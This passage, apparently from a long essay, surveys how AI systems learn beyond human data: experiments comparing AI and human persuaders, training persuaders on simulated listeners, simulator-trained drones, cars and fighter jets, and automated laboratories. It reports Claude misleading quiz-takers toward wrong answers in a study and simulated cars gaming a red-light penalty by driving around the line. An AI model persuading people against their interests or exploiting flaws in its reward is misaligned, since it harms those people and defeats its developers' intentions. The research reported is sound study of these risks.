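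The AI's lead came from speed. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters took 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers held the AI to the debaters' pace and length, it made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37 and only tied with the coached debaters. So the models had not discovered better arguments the way AlphaGo Zero discovered better moves. The researchers had not trained them on listeners' reactions either. They used ordinary commercial models and an instruction that had worked well in the 2025 experiments. A real campaign would not slow its AI down, and training on reactions might add to the advantage it gets from speed.

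A fourth experiment measured donations. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for that charity for years. The canvassers increased the average gift by 6.6 pence and Claude by 21.3 pence.

All these conversations were in writing, between strangers, and the listeners were paid to take part. People may spend much less time talking to a chatbot when they aren't paid, and friends or trusted politicians may be harder to out-persuade than debaters.

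### How long the effects last

The effects of persuasion can last two weeks with little fading, but most of the effect disappears over longer periods. *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026) found no fading after 14 days in an experiment with 400 people. In the 2025 political experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, 36 to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. Five to ten months after the 2026 study that compared AI with human persuaders, the AI's effect on listeners' attitudes had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had dropped from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was indistinguishable from zero. The effect on donations was no longer detectable after four and a half months.

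A system meant to change beliefs permanently therefore gets its reward late, and that reward is much harder to measure. If the difference between two messages fades at the same rate as the AI's effect, a one-point lead shrinks to 0.15 points. Detecting it takes 46 times as many people, or about 450,000 per group by the earlier calculation. No research team can afford that. A company whose chatbot has hundreds of millions of weekly users might manage it, and could also find out whether the effects of repeated conversations add up, which nobody yet knows.

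### A prediction about self-interest

Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at persuading people to act against their own self-interest. The results on policy opinions do not test this prediction.

In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) paid people for correct answers on a quiz while a partner in a chat window argued for one of two options. The partner argued for the wrong option about half the time, and human partners earned money when they succeeded. When arguing for the wrong option, Claude 3.5 Sonnet persuaded people 45.7% of the time and human partners 35.4%. People who took the quiz alone got 70.2% right. On questions where the partner was misleading them, people got 62.4% right with a human and 55.1% with Claude, and their earnings also dropped.

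People also grew warier of Claude. Its lead over human persuaders started at about 13 points and shrank by about one point per question, mostly because people stopped following its wrong suggestions. A persuader that repeatedly exploits the same people may lose influence over them, unless training also rewards it for keeping their trust.

Neither result refutes Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction as worded. People lost real money in the quiz, but the persuaders were untrained, and those who lost money thought they were choosing the right answer. The donation experiment used professional persuaders, but giving a few pence to a children's charity may be just what the giver wants. Narayanan and Kapoor also had teams of people in mind, and several debaters sharing one conversation might write fast enough to catch up with an AI. But the prediction depends on trained humans being hard to beat at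 persuasion, and in text AI has now beaten them both at changing attitudes and at raising donations. The self-interest of the people being persuaded seems unlikely to reverse that result on its own.

### Simulated people

If a language model could play the listener, a persuader could practise millions of times overnight. The simplest way to set this up is to describe a person in the prompt, for example a 54-year-old nurse from Leeds who distrusts politicians, and ask the model to answer as that person would. Researchers can also give the model the transcript of an interview with a real person or train it on survey data, as *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026) describes. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues trained models on 2.9 million responses from 210 experiments. The training brought the best model's answers 36%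 closer to the distribution of people's real answers on experiments it had not seen.

Language models standing in for people can predict the average results of experiments surprisingly well. In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues had GPT-4 simulate Americans' responses in 70 survey experiments. The predicted effects had a correlation of 0.85 with the real ones and were at least as good as human forecasters' predictions.

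But a persuader has to choose between messages that are much more alike than the treatments in 70 different experiments. If the real effects of its drafts vary only a fifth as much as the effects in those experiments, and the simulation's errors stay the same size, the correlation drops from 0.85 to about 0.3. Choosing drafts by their simulated effects would still help, but much of the predicted difference between drafts would be error.

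Stand-ins are less reliable at simulating changes of mind, which are what a persuader practises on. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) asked eight models whether replies to an online post would change the view its writer had expressed, and the models' answers agreed only slightly with those of real people. *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (2026) found that simulations matched people's changes of belief only if they started from a realistic initial opinion. Demographic and personality details made no significant difference.

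Better design can make simulated listeners respond more like humans. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026) scored simulated listeners on how closely their changes in belief during a conversation matched a human's. Models with an ordinary prompt scored 64, compared with 80 for a human reference. A version that kept an explicit record of its beliefs, and updated it with each message using the rules of probability, scored 81.

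Researchers have already trained language models to persuade simulated listeners. In *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025), a small Llama model trained against a larger one and became more persuasive to models from other companies too. *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (2026) describes a method that measures the simulated listener's belief after every turn, so the persuader gets feedback on each message instead of only at the end. Measuring belief this often is hard with people, who would tire of the questions and might answer differently because of them. The persuader trained this way also became more persuasive to simulated listeners it had not trained against.

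Success with unfamiliar models is weak evidence of success with people. Language models learn from similar text, so they may share quirks, much as copies of the Diplomacy program DORA shared conventions that were useless with outsiders. According to Stanford University (2025), simulated subjects often give less varied answers than people and tend to be sycophantic, telling others what they want to hear. A persuader that practises on agreeable listeners may learn that a confident assertion is enough and never learn to deal with someone who is annoyed, bored or about to leave. More practice makes this worse, because training reinforces whatever the simulation overrates. AdLlama's scores went up while its texts got worse, even though its reward model was trained on real clicks.

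Simulations can still reduce the number of real reactions needed. *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data* (van Loon and Kanopka, 2026) proposes combining a model's predictions with people's answers instead of replacing the people. If the predictions explain half of the variation in those answers, an experiment needs roughly half as many participants. A developer could also use simulated listeners to filter out poor drafts, test the rest on people and use the results to correct the simulation.

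Records of real conversations and their effects would be useful for training an AI this way. The UK AI Security Institute, which funded the 2026 study of expert persuaders, does not share most of its transcripts, partly because someone could use them to train a more persuasive AI.

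## Engineering, driving and air combat: learning in simulators

A simulated aircraft can be a good substitute for a real one, unlike a simulated listener, because engineers understand flight well enough to write its laws into a program. An AI can practise in the simulator and then control the real aircraft. AI has already beaten champion drone pilots this way. Simulators help much less with questions such as when a new alloy will crack, because nobody can yet predict this reliably from known laws.

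### What a simulator provides, and its price

Gigaflow, a traffic simulator built at Apple, runs 360,000 times faster than real time. *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) reports that a million kilometres of driving in Gigaflow costs less than $5 of computing. Simulated crashes also hurt nobody, so an AI can learn from mistakes such as braking too late.

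A simulator can also exactly restore an earlier moment. If a car skids in a bend, the program can go back two seconds and try a gentler turn on the same wet road with the same worn tyres, so any difference in the result comes from the steering. On a real test track, the tyres would be a little more worn and the road a little drier by the second attempt.

The price is error, since every simulator leaves something out. Engineers call the resulting loss of performance in the real world the sim-to-real gap.

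### How small errors add up

Suppose a simulated run has a 1% chance at each step of departing from what would really have happened. After 10 steps, about 90% of runs (0.99^10) would still match reality, but after 100 steps only about 37% would.

The simulation lemma, which Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh introduced in 2002, turns this intuition into a bound. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, state it as

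|V − V̂| ≤ ε_R / (1 − γ) + γ ε_T / (2(1 − γ)²)

- V is the total reward that a strategy earns on average in the real world, and V̂ is what the same strategy earns in the simulator. Each step's reward lies between 0 and 1.
- γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. A reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γ^t, so roughly the next 1/(1 − γ) steps matter.
- ε_R is the largest error in the reward for a step.
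- ε_T is the largest error in the probabilities of what happens next, added up over all the possibilities. A 1% chance of going to the wrong state gives ε_T = 0.02, because one state gets one percentage point too much and another gets one too little.

Suppose the simulator's rewards are exact and ε_T is 0.02. If about 10 steps matter (γ = 0.9), a strategy's total reward is at most 10, and the lemma bounds the error at 0.9. If about 100 steps matter (γ = 0.99), the total reward is at most 100 and the error bound is 99, which is almost no guarantee. Increasing the number of steps tenfold makes the bound 110 times as large because the last term contains the square of the number of steps.

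Lobel and Parr show that the lemma exaggerates. It counts new errors in full at every step, even for runs that have already gone wrong. Their own bound is

|V − V̂| ≤ 1 / (1 − γ) − (1 − ε_R) / (1 − γ(1 − ε_T/2))

In the example, the bound allows an error of 0.83 out of 10 for the short task and 50 out of 100 for the long one. No tighter bound is possible, because an error can be exactly as large as this one allows. This happens if a machine earns 1 per step forever and a simulator wrongly gives it a 1% chance per step of breaking down for good.

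Most simulators do better than this worst case because many errors are reversible. If a gust pushes a drone five centimetres off its simulated path, its controller can detect the error and steer back. A controller that checks its sensors hundreds of times a second can tolerate thousands of slightly wrong steps. Errors do more damage when nobody can observe or undo them, as when a rocket's fuel mixture is slightly wrong at launch.

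### Why optimisation finds the errors

The lemma compares one strategy in two settings, but training searches for the strategy that does best in the simulator, which favours strategies that do better there than in reality.

Even purely random errors in a simulator can make the best-scoring design look better than it is. Suppose 1,000 wing designs are equally good, and the simulator's score for each is off by a random amount with a standard deviation of 5%. The design with the best score will look about 16% better than it is. With a million designs, it will look about 24% better, although the extra search has found nothing better. Lobel and Parr's result limits the harm, because the strategy that is best in the simulator falls short of the truly best one by at most twice the bound on the simulator's error.

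Systematic errors are worse because a learner can exploit them repeatedly. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) trained simulated cars on a map of Tartu, Estonia, where the team hopes to deploy a real car. In early experiments, the simulated cars took sharp curves at speeds no real car could manage, until the researchers limited the tyres' grip.

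Some cars also learned to run red lights without being penalised. The simulator represented each light as a line across the lane entering the intersection and penalised cars for crossing it on red. These cars swerved into the oncoming lane and drove around the end of the line. The researchers inspected 110 red-light violations in a later test and found that about 16% were of this kind. Most of the others arose because the test defined a violation differently from the training simulator.

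Anyone watching these cars can see the mistake, but an aircraft part that exploits a small error in an airflow simulation may look excellent until someone tests it in a wind tunnel.

### Narrowing the sim-to-real gap

One remedy is to vary the simulator's settings at random during training, which researchers call domain randomisation. If a drone's simulated motors are sometimes 30% too weak and sometimes 30% too strong, the controller has to learn to fly across the whole range, and it should then work on a real drone whose motors are within that range. *Deep Drone Racing* (2019) found that a controller trained on plentiful simulated data coped better with visual distractions and changes in lighting than one trained only on real data.

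Sisask and colleagues multiplied each car's steering and acceleration by hidden factors between 0.9 and 1.1. The network controlling the car did not receive these factors, so it had to adjust to how the car responded. Cars trained without this variation made no meaningful progress when moved to CARLA, a more detailed driving simulator. But a controller prepared for many conditions may be slower or more cautious than one tuned to the real machine.

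Another remedy is to correct the simulator with measurements from the real machine. Engineers fly a drone, compare its path with the simulated one and train the simulator to reproduce the difference. This can take little data because the laws of motion already predict most of the path. But the corrections may not hold for a different drone or track.

Developers can also keep adjusting the controller on the real hardware, which tests it against all the physical effects at once, including those nobody thought to simulate. A small robot can practise this way for hours, but a fighter jet is expensive to fly and could crash. With aircraft like this, developers therefore tend to fly a finished controller, retrain it on the ground using what they learned, and fly it again.

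### Racing drones against champions

Drone racing pilots wear headsets that show the view from the drone's camera and steer it through a series of gates at speeds that can exceed 100 km/h. Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues built Swift, the first autonomous drone to win races against human champions while relying only on its own sensors and computer (*Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning*, 2023).

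Swift's controller learned in a simulator, without copying human flights. It was rewarded for getting closer to the next gate, keeping that gate in view and giving smooth commands, and penalised for crashing. Training ran 100 simulated drones in parallel for 100 million steps, which took 50 minutes on one workstation.

The researchers then flew the drone around the real track for about 50 seconds in total, while cameras in the hall recorded its exact position. They used the recordings to model the errors in the simulator's physics and in the drone's estimate of its position. After that, they trained the controller for another 20 million steps in the corrected simulator. A second round of corrections brought almost no improvement.

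Swift won 15 of 25 races against three champions, who had practised on the track for a week, and its best time was half a second faster than any of theirs. It reacted in 40 milliseconds, compared with an average of 220 for expert pilots, and could sense its own acceleration, which a pilot on the ground can't feel. But the pilots' cameras produced four times as many images per second. Part of Swift's lead came from better flying, with tighter turns and the shortest line around the track. Eight of its ten defeats involved a collision with a gate or the opponent. It had not learned to take account of the other drone or to recover from a crash.

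Kaufmann and colleagues also tested other methods in a simulator with more realistic physics and sensor errors. None completed a lap, including a controller trained with domain randomisation. This comparison favoured Swift because it had learned from real measurements. The other methods improved when they received the same data on sensor errors, but only Swift completed the track reliably.

Heavy randomisation did work for a later drone, which won a race in Abu Dhabi in April 2025. *MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, 2026) describes the system. The organisers allowed no external tracking cameras and no precise measurement of the track, so the researchers could not correct their simulator as Swift's developers had. Instead, they varied most of the simulator's physical settings by 40 to 50%. The resulting network had only three layers of 64 artificial neurons and sent commands straight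 to the motors 500 times a second.

MonoRace beat three human world champions in a knockout tournament. Its best time for two laps was 16.56 seconds, while the fastest human time in those rounds was 19.14 seconds. It finished its fastest flight even though the forces on the drone sometimes differed from the simulator's standard values by more than 30%. The simulator predicted lap times well but was worse at predicting crashes, because it did not properly model the drone's errors in estimating its position from camera images.

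The best drones are faster than the best people but not yet as reliable, so people can still win such races. Dajani (2026) reports in *Human edges AI in dramatic drone racing finale in Abu Dhabi* that the human champion Minchan Kim beat a drone from another team, TII Racing, in a best-of-nine final in January 2026. The score was four wins each when the AI drone clipped a gate and failed to recover, according to DroneDJ (2026).

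All these systems also depend on human design outside the part that learned to fly. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Agentic Game Development as a Verifiable Trajectory Data Engine* that the quality of feedback limits progress more than data or computing power does. Drone racing fits that claim well because the rules define success, a simulator supplies practice, and an hour of training is enough. A drone chasing a vehicle through an unfamiliar forest has no equivalent to the map of gates used in racing.

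### Self-play on the road

Traffic is harder to simulate than a racing drone because it involves other people. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues used one network to control every car, truck, cyclist and pedestrian in Gigaflow, up to 150 at a time, and the network learned from all their experiences. This let them avoid modelling people from data.

Each road user received rewards for reaching its destination and staying in its lane, and penalties for collisions, running red lights and abrupt movements. The weights of these rewards and penalties varied at random, so some drivers were cautious, others ran red lights, and a few drove against the traffic. No driver could see another's goals or weights, so each had to learn to handle many kinds of behaviour, as a drone's controller does when its simulated motors vary.

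The largest networks drove 1.6 billion kilometres, or about 9,500 years of driving, in under ten days on one machine with eight graphics chips. This cost less than $8,000 at the quoted price. Merging in heavy traffic and turning across oncoming cars became reliable only after 90 million to 1.6 billion kilometres. The network was trained without human driving data, yet it outperformed the best specialised systems on three driving benchmarks, two of them based on recordings of real traffic.

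In a long simulation, the network averaged 3 million kilometres between incidents, while American drivers average about 829,000 kilometres per crash reported to the police. This doesn't show that the network is safer than a person, because every other simulated road user was a copy of it, set to put safety first. It also received the positions and speeds of nearby cars directly, rather than having to find them in camera images. The benchmarks only partly test driving among people, because simple formulas controlled the other cars, even when those cars followed routes that human drivers had taken.

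Sisask and colleagues tried a similar approach and got much worse results. Of their network types, the one that did better at completing routes scored 29 out of 100 for overall driving on one set of CARLA routes, compared with 93 for Gigaflow's network. Their network was about a tenth the size and had trained for 57 simulated years instead of 9,500, and Gigaflow had trained on CARLA's maps. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about the method's limits, but it does show that self-play in a simulator doesn't always produce a good driver.

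Driving programs trained by self-play face the same problem with conventions as the Diplomacy programs. *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025) points out that self-play has mostly succeeded in variants of zero-sum games, whereas drivers often gain by cooperating, for instance when one of two cars pulls over on a narrow road. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) warn that cars trained only against copies of themselves can settle on "alien" conventions that are effective but do not suit people. They added 30 minutes of human driving data to nudge the cars towards normal behaviour. After 15 hours of training on one consumer graphics card, the networks coordinated well with recorded human drivers they had not trained on.

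Self-play may not be the main source of the gains. *DriveZero* (2026) compared a network that controlled only its own car with a self-play network that also controlled up to ten others. The self-play network had no consistent advantage, even though it went through twice as many training updates. Most of the benefit in that experiment seems to come from practising in simulated traffic, regardless of what controls the other cars.

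Adding realistic camera images slows training in simulators. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) describes a trade-off between the speed and realism of driving simulators, and trains AI drivers on simpler images to keep the speed. The fastest simulators leave out a large part of real driving, which is working out what is on the road from sensor data.

### Dogfights in simulators and in the air

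Air combat has a more direct military use. In August 2020 DARPA, the US military's research agency, held the AlphaDogfight Trials, in which AI programs flew simulated F-16 fighters against one another. Heron Systems' program won, then beat an experienced Air Force pilot in a simulator by five fights to none, according to *On games and simulators as a platform for development of artificial intelligence* (2021).

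*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (Pope, Ide and colleagues, 2021) explains how the runner-up learned. A plane damaged its opponent by keeping it within a narrow cone ahead of its nose, between 500 and 3,000 feet away. The damage per second fell linearly from 1 at 500 feet to 0 at 3,000 feet. Each fight lasted at most 300 simulated seconds, with 50 decisions per second.

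A beginner almost never gets an opponent into that cone, so the damage score alone gave it too little to learn from. Lockheed Martin's developers worked with fighter pilots and added rewards for reaching good positions. They trained several networks for different situations and another to choose among them. The finished program also beat a graduate of the Air Force's F-16 weapons instructor course 5–0. It had not copied human flights, but its rewards drew on a good deal of human expertise.

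The simulator also gave the programs exact data on the opponent's position, speed and orientation, which a real pilot has to estimate by eye or from imperfect sensors. The 5–0 scores therefore show superhuman skill at the simulated contest, which was easier for a computer than a real dogfight would be.

In December 2022 several teams loaded their programs into the X-62A, a modified two-seat F-16 that can imitate the handling of other aircraft. DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) reports that the flights had no major problems but differed in some ways from the simulations. The weapons and opponents in those flights were still simulated, and a safety pilot was on board.

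The X-62A flew dogfights against crewed F-16s in 2023. Kohler (2024) reports in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* that the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour, and that the safety pilots never had to switch off the AI. The developers changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 test flights. The US Air Force's research laboratory (AFRL) says its team could update a program from flight data and fly the new version within hours.

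The programme's managers did not announce who won, and their head told Breaking Defense that asking this "doesn't necessarily capture the nuance" of the tests. The flights showed that a program trained in a simulator can safely control a real fighter in close combat, but they did not provide public evidence that it fights better than a human pilot in the air.

The tests have since moved closer to real operations. D'Urso (2026), in *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod*, reports that in 2026 the X-62A used an infrared sensor to make 27 autonomous intercepts of airborne targets over eight flights. The AI therefore had to work with real sensor data instead of the perfect information in the 2020 simulator. DARPA (2026) also reports that an AI has flown a standard F-16 with an added control kit, so tests no longer depend on one unusual aircraft.

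Aviation Week's *DARPA Prepares To Tackle Next CCA Autonomy Challenge* describes mock dogfights by AI as routine and combat beyond visual range as the next step. In such combat, pilots fire missiles at opponents they cannot see, and the result depends on how well each side's radar, jamming and missiles perform. Opponents keep this secret, so a simulator may well get it wrong.

Moving to a different aircraft is a more manageable problem. In *BVR Sim* (2026), tactics that a program had learned only in a simulated F-16 carried over fairly well to four other simulated aircraft when each had its own low-level controller, which turns tactical commands into movements of the control surfaces. The program won 45.5% of its fights with these controllers, but only 13.2% with the F-16's controller in every aircraft.

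### Which engineering problems have good simulators

Engineering gives power through better control of existing machines and through new ones. Both depend on how closely the simulator matches the real machine.

| Problem | What simulators capture well | What they tend to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Logic of a digital circuit | The output for any input | Very little, since factories build chips to follow the logic |
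| Aircraft in ordinary flight | Lift, drag and handling | Ice, damage and rare kinds of airflow |
| Racing drone at its limits | Most of its motion | Turbulence around the propellers, blurred images |
| Metal part under load for years | The average stress in each area | The tiny flaw where a crack will start |
| Manufacturing | The planned sequence of steps | Worn tools, impure materials, differences between batches |
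| Complete product, such as a new missile | Many of the parts separately | How the parts affect each other, and how people handle it |

Circuit design is one of the more favourable areas for AI to learn without human data, because engineers can check by computer that a simplified circuit computes the same function as the original. AlphaEvolve, for example, found a simplification of an arithmetic circuit that Google included in the design of an upcoming AI chip.

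Chip layout is a less clear case. In 2021 Google researchers reported in *Nature* that a program trained by reinforcement learning could arrange a chip's large components in under six hours, with results at least as good as human engineers'. Its reward was a quick estimate based on the wires' length and crowding, because a full evaluation takes much longer. Google has since used such layouts in several generations of its AI chips.

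Researchers at the University of California, San Diego, rebuilt the method and found in 2023 that older search methods and commercial software often did better. Google replied that the researchers had not first trained the program on other chips and had used much less computing power. *Nature* reviewed Google's paper and did not retract it. The chips Google built show that the layouts are good enough for production, but showing that reinforcement learning beats the best alternatives would require a comparison on the same chips with equal effort.

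Simulators of electromagnetic fields are also reliable enough to design hardware. In 2006 NASA launched three small satellites with an antenna designed by an evolutionary algorithm. The algorithm varied the shape of a bent wire and kept the versions that did well in simulation. The resulting antenna was oddly shaped, but it worked.

With a good physics simulator, a network can learn to control fusion plasma. A tokamak is a ring-shaped chamber that uses magnets to hold plasma too hot for any wall to contain. In 2022 DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center in Lausanne reported training a network in a simulator to adjust the 19 magnetic coils of a real tokamak 10,000 times a second. It worked on the machine without further training and held the plasma in several shapes, including two separate droplets at once. During training, the developers had discouraged it from entering conditions that the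 simulator was known to model badly. The network spared engineers much of the work of designing separate controllers by hand, but holding a plasma in shape for a second or two is only a small part of building a power station.

In all these control problems, the machine already existed and engineers could measure it. Fifty seconds of flight were enough to correct Swift's simulator. Engineers can't measure a new rocket engine until somebody builds a prototype, and a failed test may destroy it. An AI can still discard thousands of bad designs in simulation, which reduces the number of prototypes needed. How much time this saves depends on whether simulators capture the problems that cause the delay. If most of the delay comes from cracked turbine blades and faulty welds, a better simulation of the airflow will not shorten it much.

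### Simulators learned from data

Where nobody can write down the rules, developers can train a neural network, called a world model, to predict what happens next from the present situation and an action. A world model trained on recordings of real streets, for example, can generate street scenes for a driving system to practise in. Swift's corrections were a limited version of this idea, because they learned from data only what the physics equations had missed. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues suggest combining self-play with learned simulation of camera images, which would fill the largest gap in Gigaflow.

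Errors add up in learned simulators as they do in hand-written ones, and often faster. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that some researchers therefore let a learner practise in such a model for fewer than ten steps at a time before returning to real data. This works if recorded situations provide plenty of starting points, but plans whose results appear much later become hard to learn.

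It is also hard to tell whether a world model is right. Zhou and colleagues observe that there is no cheap and reliable way to check whether a generated video obeys physics. Developers rely on human raters and on statistics that compare generated videos with real ones. These measures can give a high score to a video in which a realistic-looking glass falls through a table. An AI that practises in such a world could learn to rely on its false physics.

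Zhou and colleagues propose training world models with game engines, the software that runs video games. An engine can automatically check whether objects overlap or whether a character can reach the door, while human developers judge the scene's quality. Their system got the best score on their own test of 200 scene-editing tasks. But the engine checks a scene only against the rules that programmers gave it. If those rules treat every metal beam as unbreakable, an unsafe bridge can pass every check.

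No amount of training or increase in network size can give a world model facts that its data and known laws do not determine. Suppose two possible worlds both fit every recorded measurement and every known law, but a new alloy would last ten years in a jet engine in one and two years in the other. The same training would produce the same model in both worlds, so its prediction would be wrong in at least one.

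The argument does not cover facts that follow from known laws but that nobody has calculated yet. If quantum mechanics determines how long the alloy lasts, the obstacle is the amount of computation required, and a network trained on smaller calculations may find a good approximation with far less. A world model can also show where its predictions are uncertain, which helps engineers choose the most informative test, but they still have to heat the alloy in a furnace and wait for the result.

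## Science: learning from experiments that AI runs

When known laws and existing records can't settle a question, such as how long a new alloy will last, answering it requires an experiment. AI systems can now choose experiments and direct robots that carry them out. Because the results come from the physical world, human knowledge doesn't limit what an AI can learn this way. But the results can't arrive faster than the physical processes involved, such as cells growing or a furnace heating.

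### The loop of an automated laboratory

In an automated laboratory, a model proposes experiments, robots carry them out, instruments measure the results, and the model uses the measurements to propose the next experiments. OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks connected GPT-5 to such a laboratory in Boston. *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer* describes how Smith, Wong and colleagues used this system to make a protein more cheaply.

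The process makes protein without living cells. Robots mix DNA that encodes the protein with lysate (the contents of broken-open bacteria), salts, sugars and other chemicals. The test protein glows green, so a mixture's brightness shows how much protein it has made.

1. GPT-5 designed plates with 384 tiny wells. A plate tested 78 mixtures in four wells each, and the remaining wells held controls and known amounts of the protein.
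2. A program rejected designs that the robots could not carry out.
3. The robots filled the wells, usually kept them at 30°C for 20 hours, and measured their brightness.
4. GPT-5 received the yields, wrote notes on what might explain them, and designed the next plates.

The laboratory completed six rounds in six months and tested about 36,000 mixtures. The best mixture produced protein for $422 a gram, 40% less than the $698 for the best published recipe.

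The published figures imply that most of the saving per litre came from Ginkgo's standard procedure rather than from GPT-5. The procedure put smaller, fixed amounts of lysate and DNA into every well, and these two ingredients had made up over 90% of the cost of the earlier recipe. GPT-5 found mixtures that yielded 27% more protein from the smaller amounts, but Ginkgo's staff also improved the lysate and the DNA halfway through. At the same point, GPT-5 got a computer, internet access and the paper describing the earlier recipe. OpenAI stresses that GPT-5 then needed only three rounds to set the record, but because all these changes happened at once, nobody can tell how much each one helped.

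People also had to make the feedback reliable. In the first round, GPT-5 flagged in its notes variation of more than 40% between wells that should have been identical. The staff reformulated several chemicals, which brought the typical variation down to 17%.

Even a real experiment can be a proxy. The record mixture made 3.04 grams per litre in larger tubes but only 0.29 in the wells, probably because less oxygen reaches the liquid there. Another mixture made more in the wells (0.78) but less in the tubes (2.77), so choosing by the wells alone would have picked the wrong one.

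### Choosing the next experiment

Because each experiment is expensive, the choice of the next one matters. A program that always tests the recipe with the highest predicted yield will keep refining what it already knows. Many automated laboratories instead use a score that also rewards uncertainty, such as expected improvement. This is the average amount by which a result would beat the record, counting every result below the record as zero. If the predicted result follows a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and the record is b, then

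expected improvement = (μ − b) Φ(z) + σ φ(z), with z = (μ − b) / σ

Here φ is the height of the standard bell curve at z, and Φ is the share of the curve that lies below z.

Suppose the record yield is 3.0 grams per litre. Recipe A is a slight variation on the record-holding recipe, with a predicted yield of 3.1 and a standard deviation of 0.1. Recipe B uses an unfamiliar sugar and has a predicted yield of 2.8 with a standard deviation of 0.6. A has an 84% chance of beating the record and B only 37%, but the expected improvement is 0.11 for A and 0.15 for B. B is the better choice because it might beat the record by a lot. Testing B would also give the model more information, since the result would change its predictions for every recipe with that sugar.

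Choosing a few hundred recipes at once is harder, because those with the highest scores may all be near-copies of B, so the program also has to spread its choices out. Smith and colleagues left much of this weighing to GPT-5. In some rounds another language model criticised and ranked the designs, and in others there was no ranking. In the last round, the researchers graded GPT-5's reasoning partly on whether it encouraged variety. Costs fell both with and without the critic, and good recipes came from designs it had scored low as well as from those it had scored high.

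GPT-5 also had an advantage over a program given only the formula, because it had been trained on writing about chemistry. It suggested several of the ingredients that made the earlier recipe cheap before the researchers showed it that recipe. Human writing therefore meant that fewer experiments were needed, just as it keeps DeepSeek's models from having to guess at random.

### Parallel samples and sequential rounds

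A laboratory that takes a week to make, test and analyse its samples can complete 52 rounds of experiments a year, however many samples each round contains. AlphaGo Zero played about 1.6 million games a day. If its developers had updated the network only once every thousand games, it would still have completed 1,600 rounds a day. The laboratory would need about 31 years to complete that many.

Running more tests in each round can make up for having fewer rounds, but the number of tests needed rises steeply. For example, in an enzyme with 300 amino acids, a chemist could swap each one for 19 others. That gives 5,700 possible single changes, which a large laboratory could test in one round. If it keeps the best change, tests another 5,700 on top of it, and then does so once more, it reaches a good combination of three changes after about 17,000 tests. To find the best combination of three in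 a single round, it would have to test about 30 billion, more than any laboratory can run. However, the step-by-step search can miss changes that help only in combination.

Manifold Bio, a drug discovery company, reports testing a million designed proteins against 127 targets in one of the largest parallel experiments. A million is about a sixteenth of the possible variants of the enzyme with just two changes.

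The length of a round depends mostly on what the experiment has to wait for. Some chemical reactions finish in minutes. The table gives rough figures for slower work, assuming each round starts as soon as the previous one ends.

| Field | What a round waits for | Time per round | Rounds in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cell-free protein production | Incubation | 1 day | 3,650 |
| Designed proteins | Making and testing them | 3 weeks | 170 |
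| Ecology of annual plants | A growing season | 1 year | 10 |
| Ageing in mice | A mouse's lifetime | 2 to 3 years | 3 to 5 |
| New medicines | Development and trials | 10 to 15 years | 1 at most |

The figure for medicines is from heise online's *OpenAI introduces GPT-Rosalind*. The figure for designed proteins is from Twist Bioscience's *Twist independently evaluated Claude's AI-designed protein binders*, which describes testing 1,260 proteins in under three weeks. Real laboratories are slower than the table suggests. At Ginkgo, incubation took less than a day, but each round of experiments took a month on average because people also had to prepare materials, fix problems and wait for machines.

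### What AlphaFold learned from

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Measuring one shape can take months or years. In 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted many shapes from the amino acid sequence about as accurately as experiments measure them, which no person can come close to doing.

AlphaFold learned this by training on about 170,000 structures from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that researchers have been filling since 1971, not by running its own experiments. A laboratory measuring one structure a week would need more than 3,000 years to produce that many. AlphaFold also compared the sequences of related proteins from many species, which show which changes have survived natural selection.

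People collected these data by measuring protein structures, so a model trained on the data learns what proteins do. It doesn't learn what people think is good, as a model trained on chess players' moves does. It can therefore become far better than any person at predicting structures, as long as the new protein is similar enough to those in the archive. AlphaFold does much less well on proteins that have no fixed shape, which are hard to measure.

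Few other fields have such an archive, and size alone is not enough. The main database of inorganic crystals has about 200,000 entries, yet chemists still dispute how well AI predicts new crystals. One reason may be that the database contains compounds that people have made but not the recipes that failed. A model can learn from it what a stable crystal looks like, but much less about which crystals nobody can make. Automated laboratories could supply the missing failures, since they record every attempt.

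### Proteins that bind to a target

Many medicines work by binding to a protein in the body. Early attempts to design new binding proteins by computer required testing tens or hundreds of thousands of designs. With models that build on the same archive of structures, researchers now find binders by testing tens or hundreds. *Zero-shot antibody design in a 24-well plate* (2025) reports that a model called Chai-2 produced at least one binding antibody for half of 52 targets in a single round of testing, with at most 20 designs per target.

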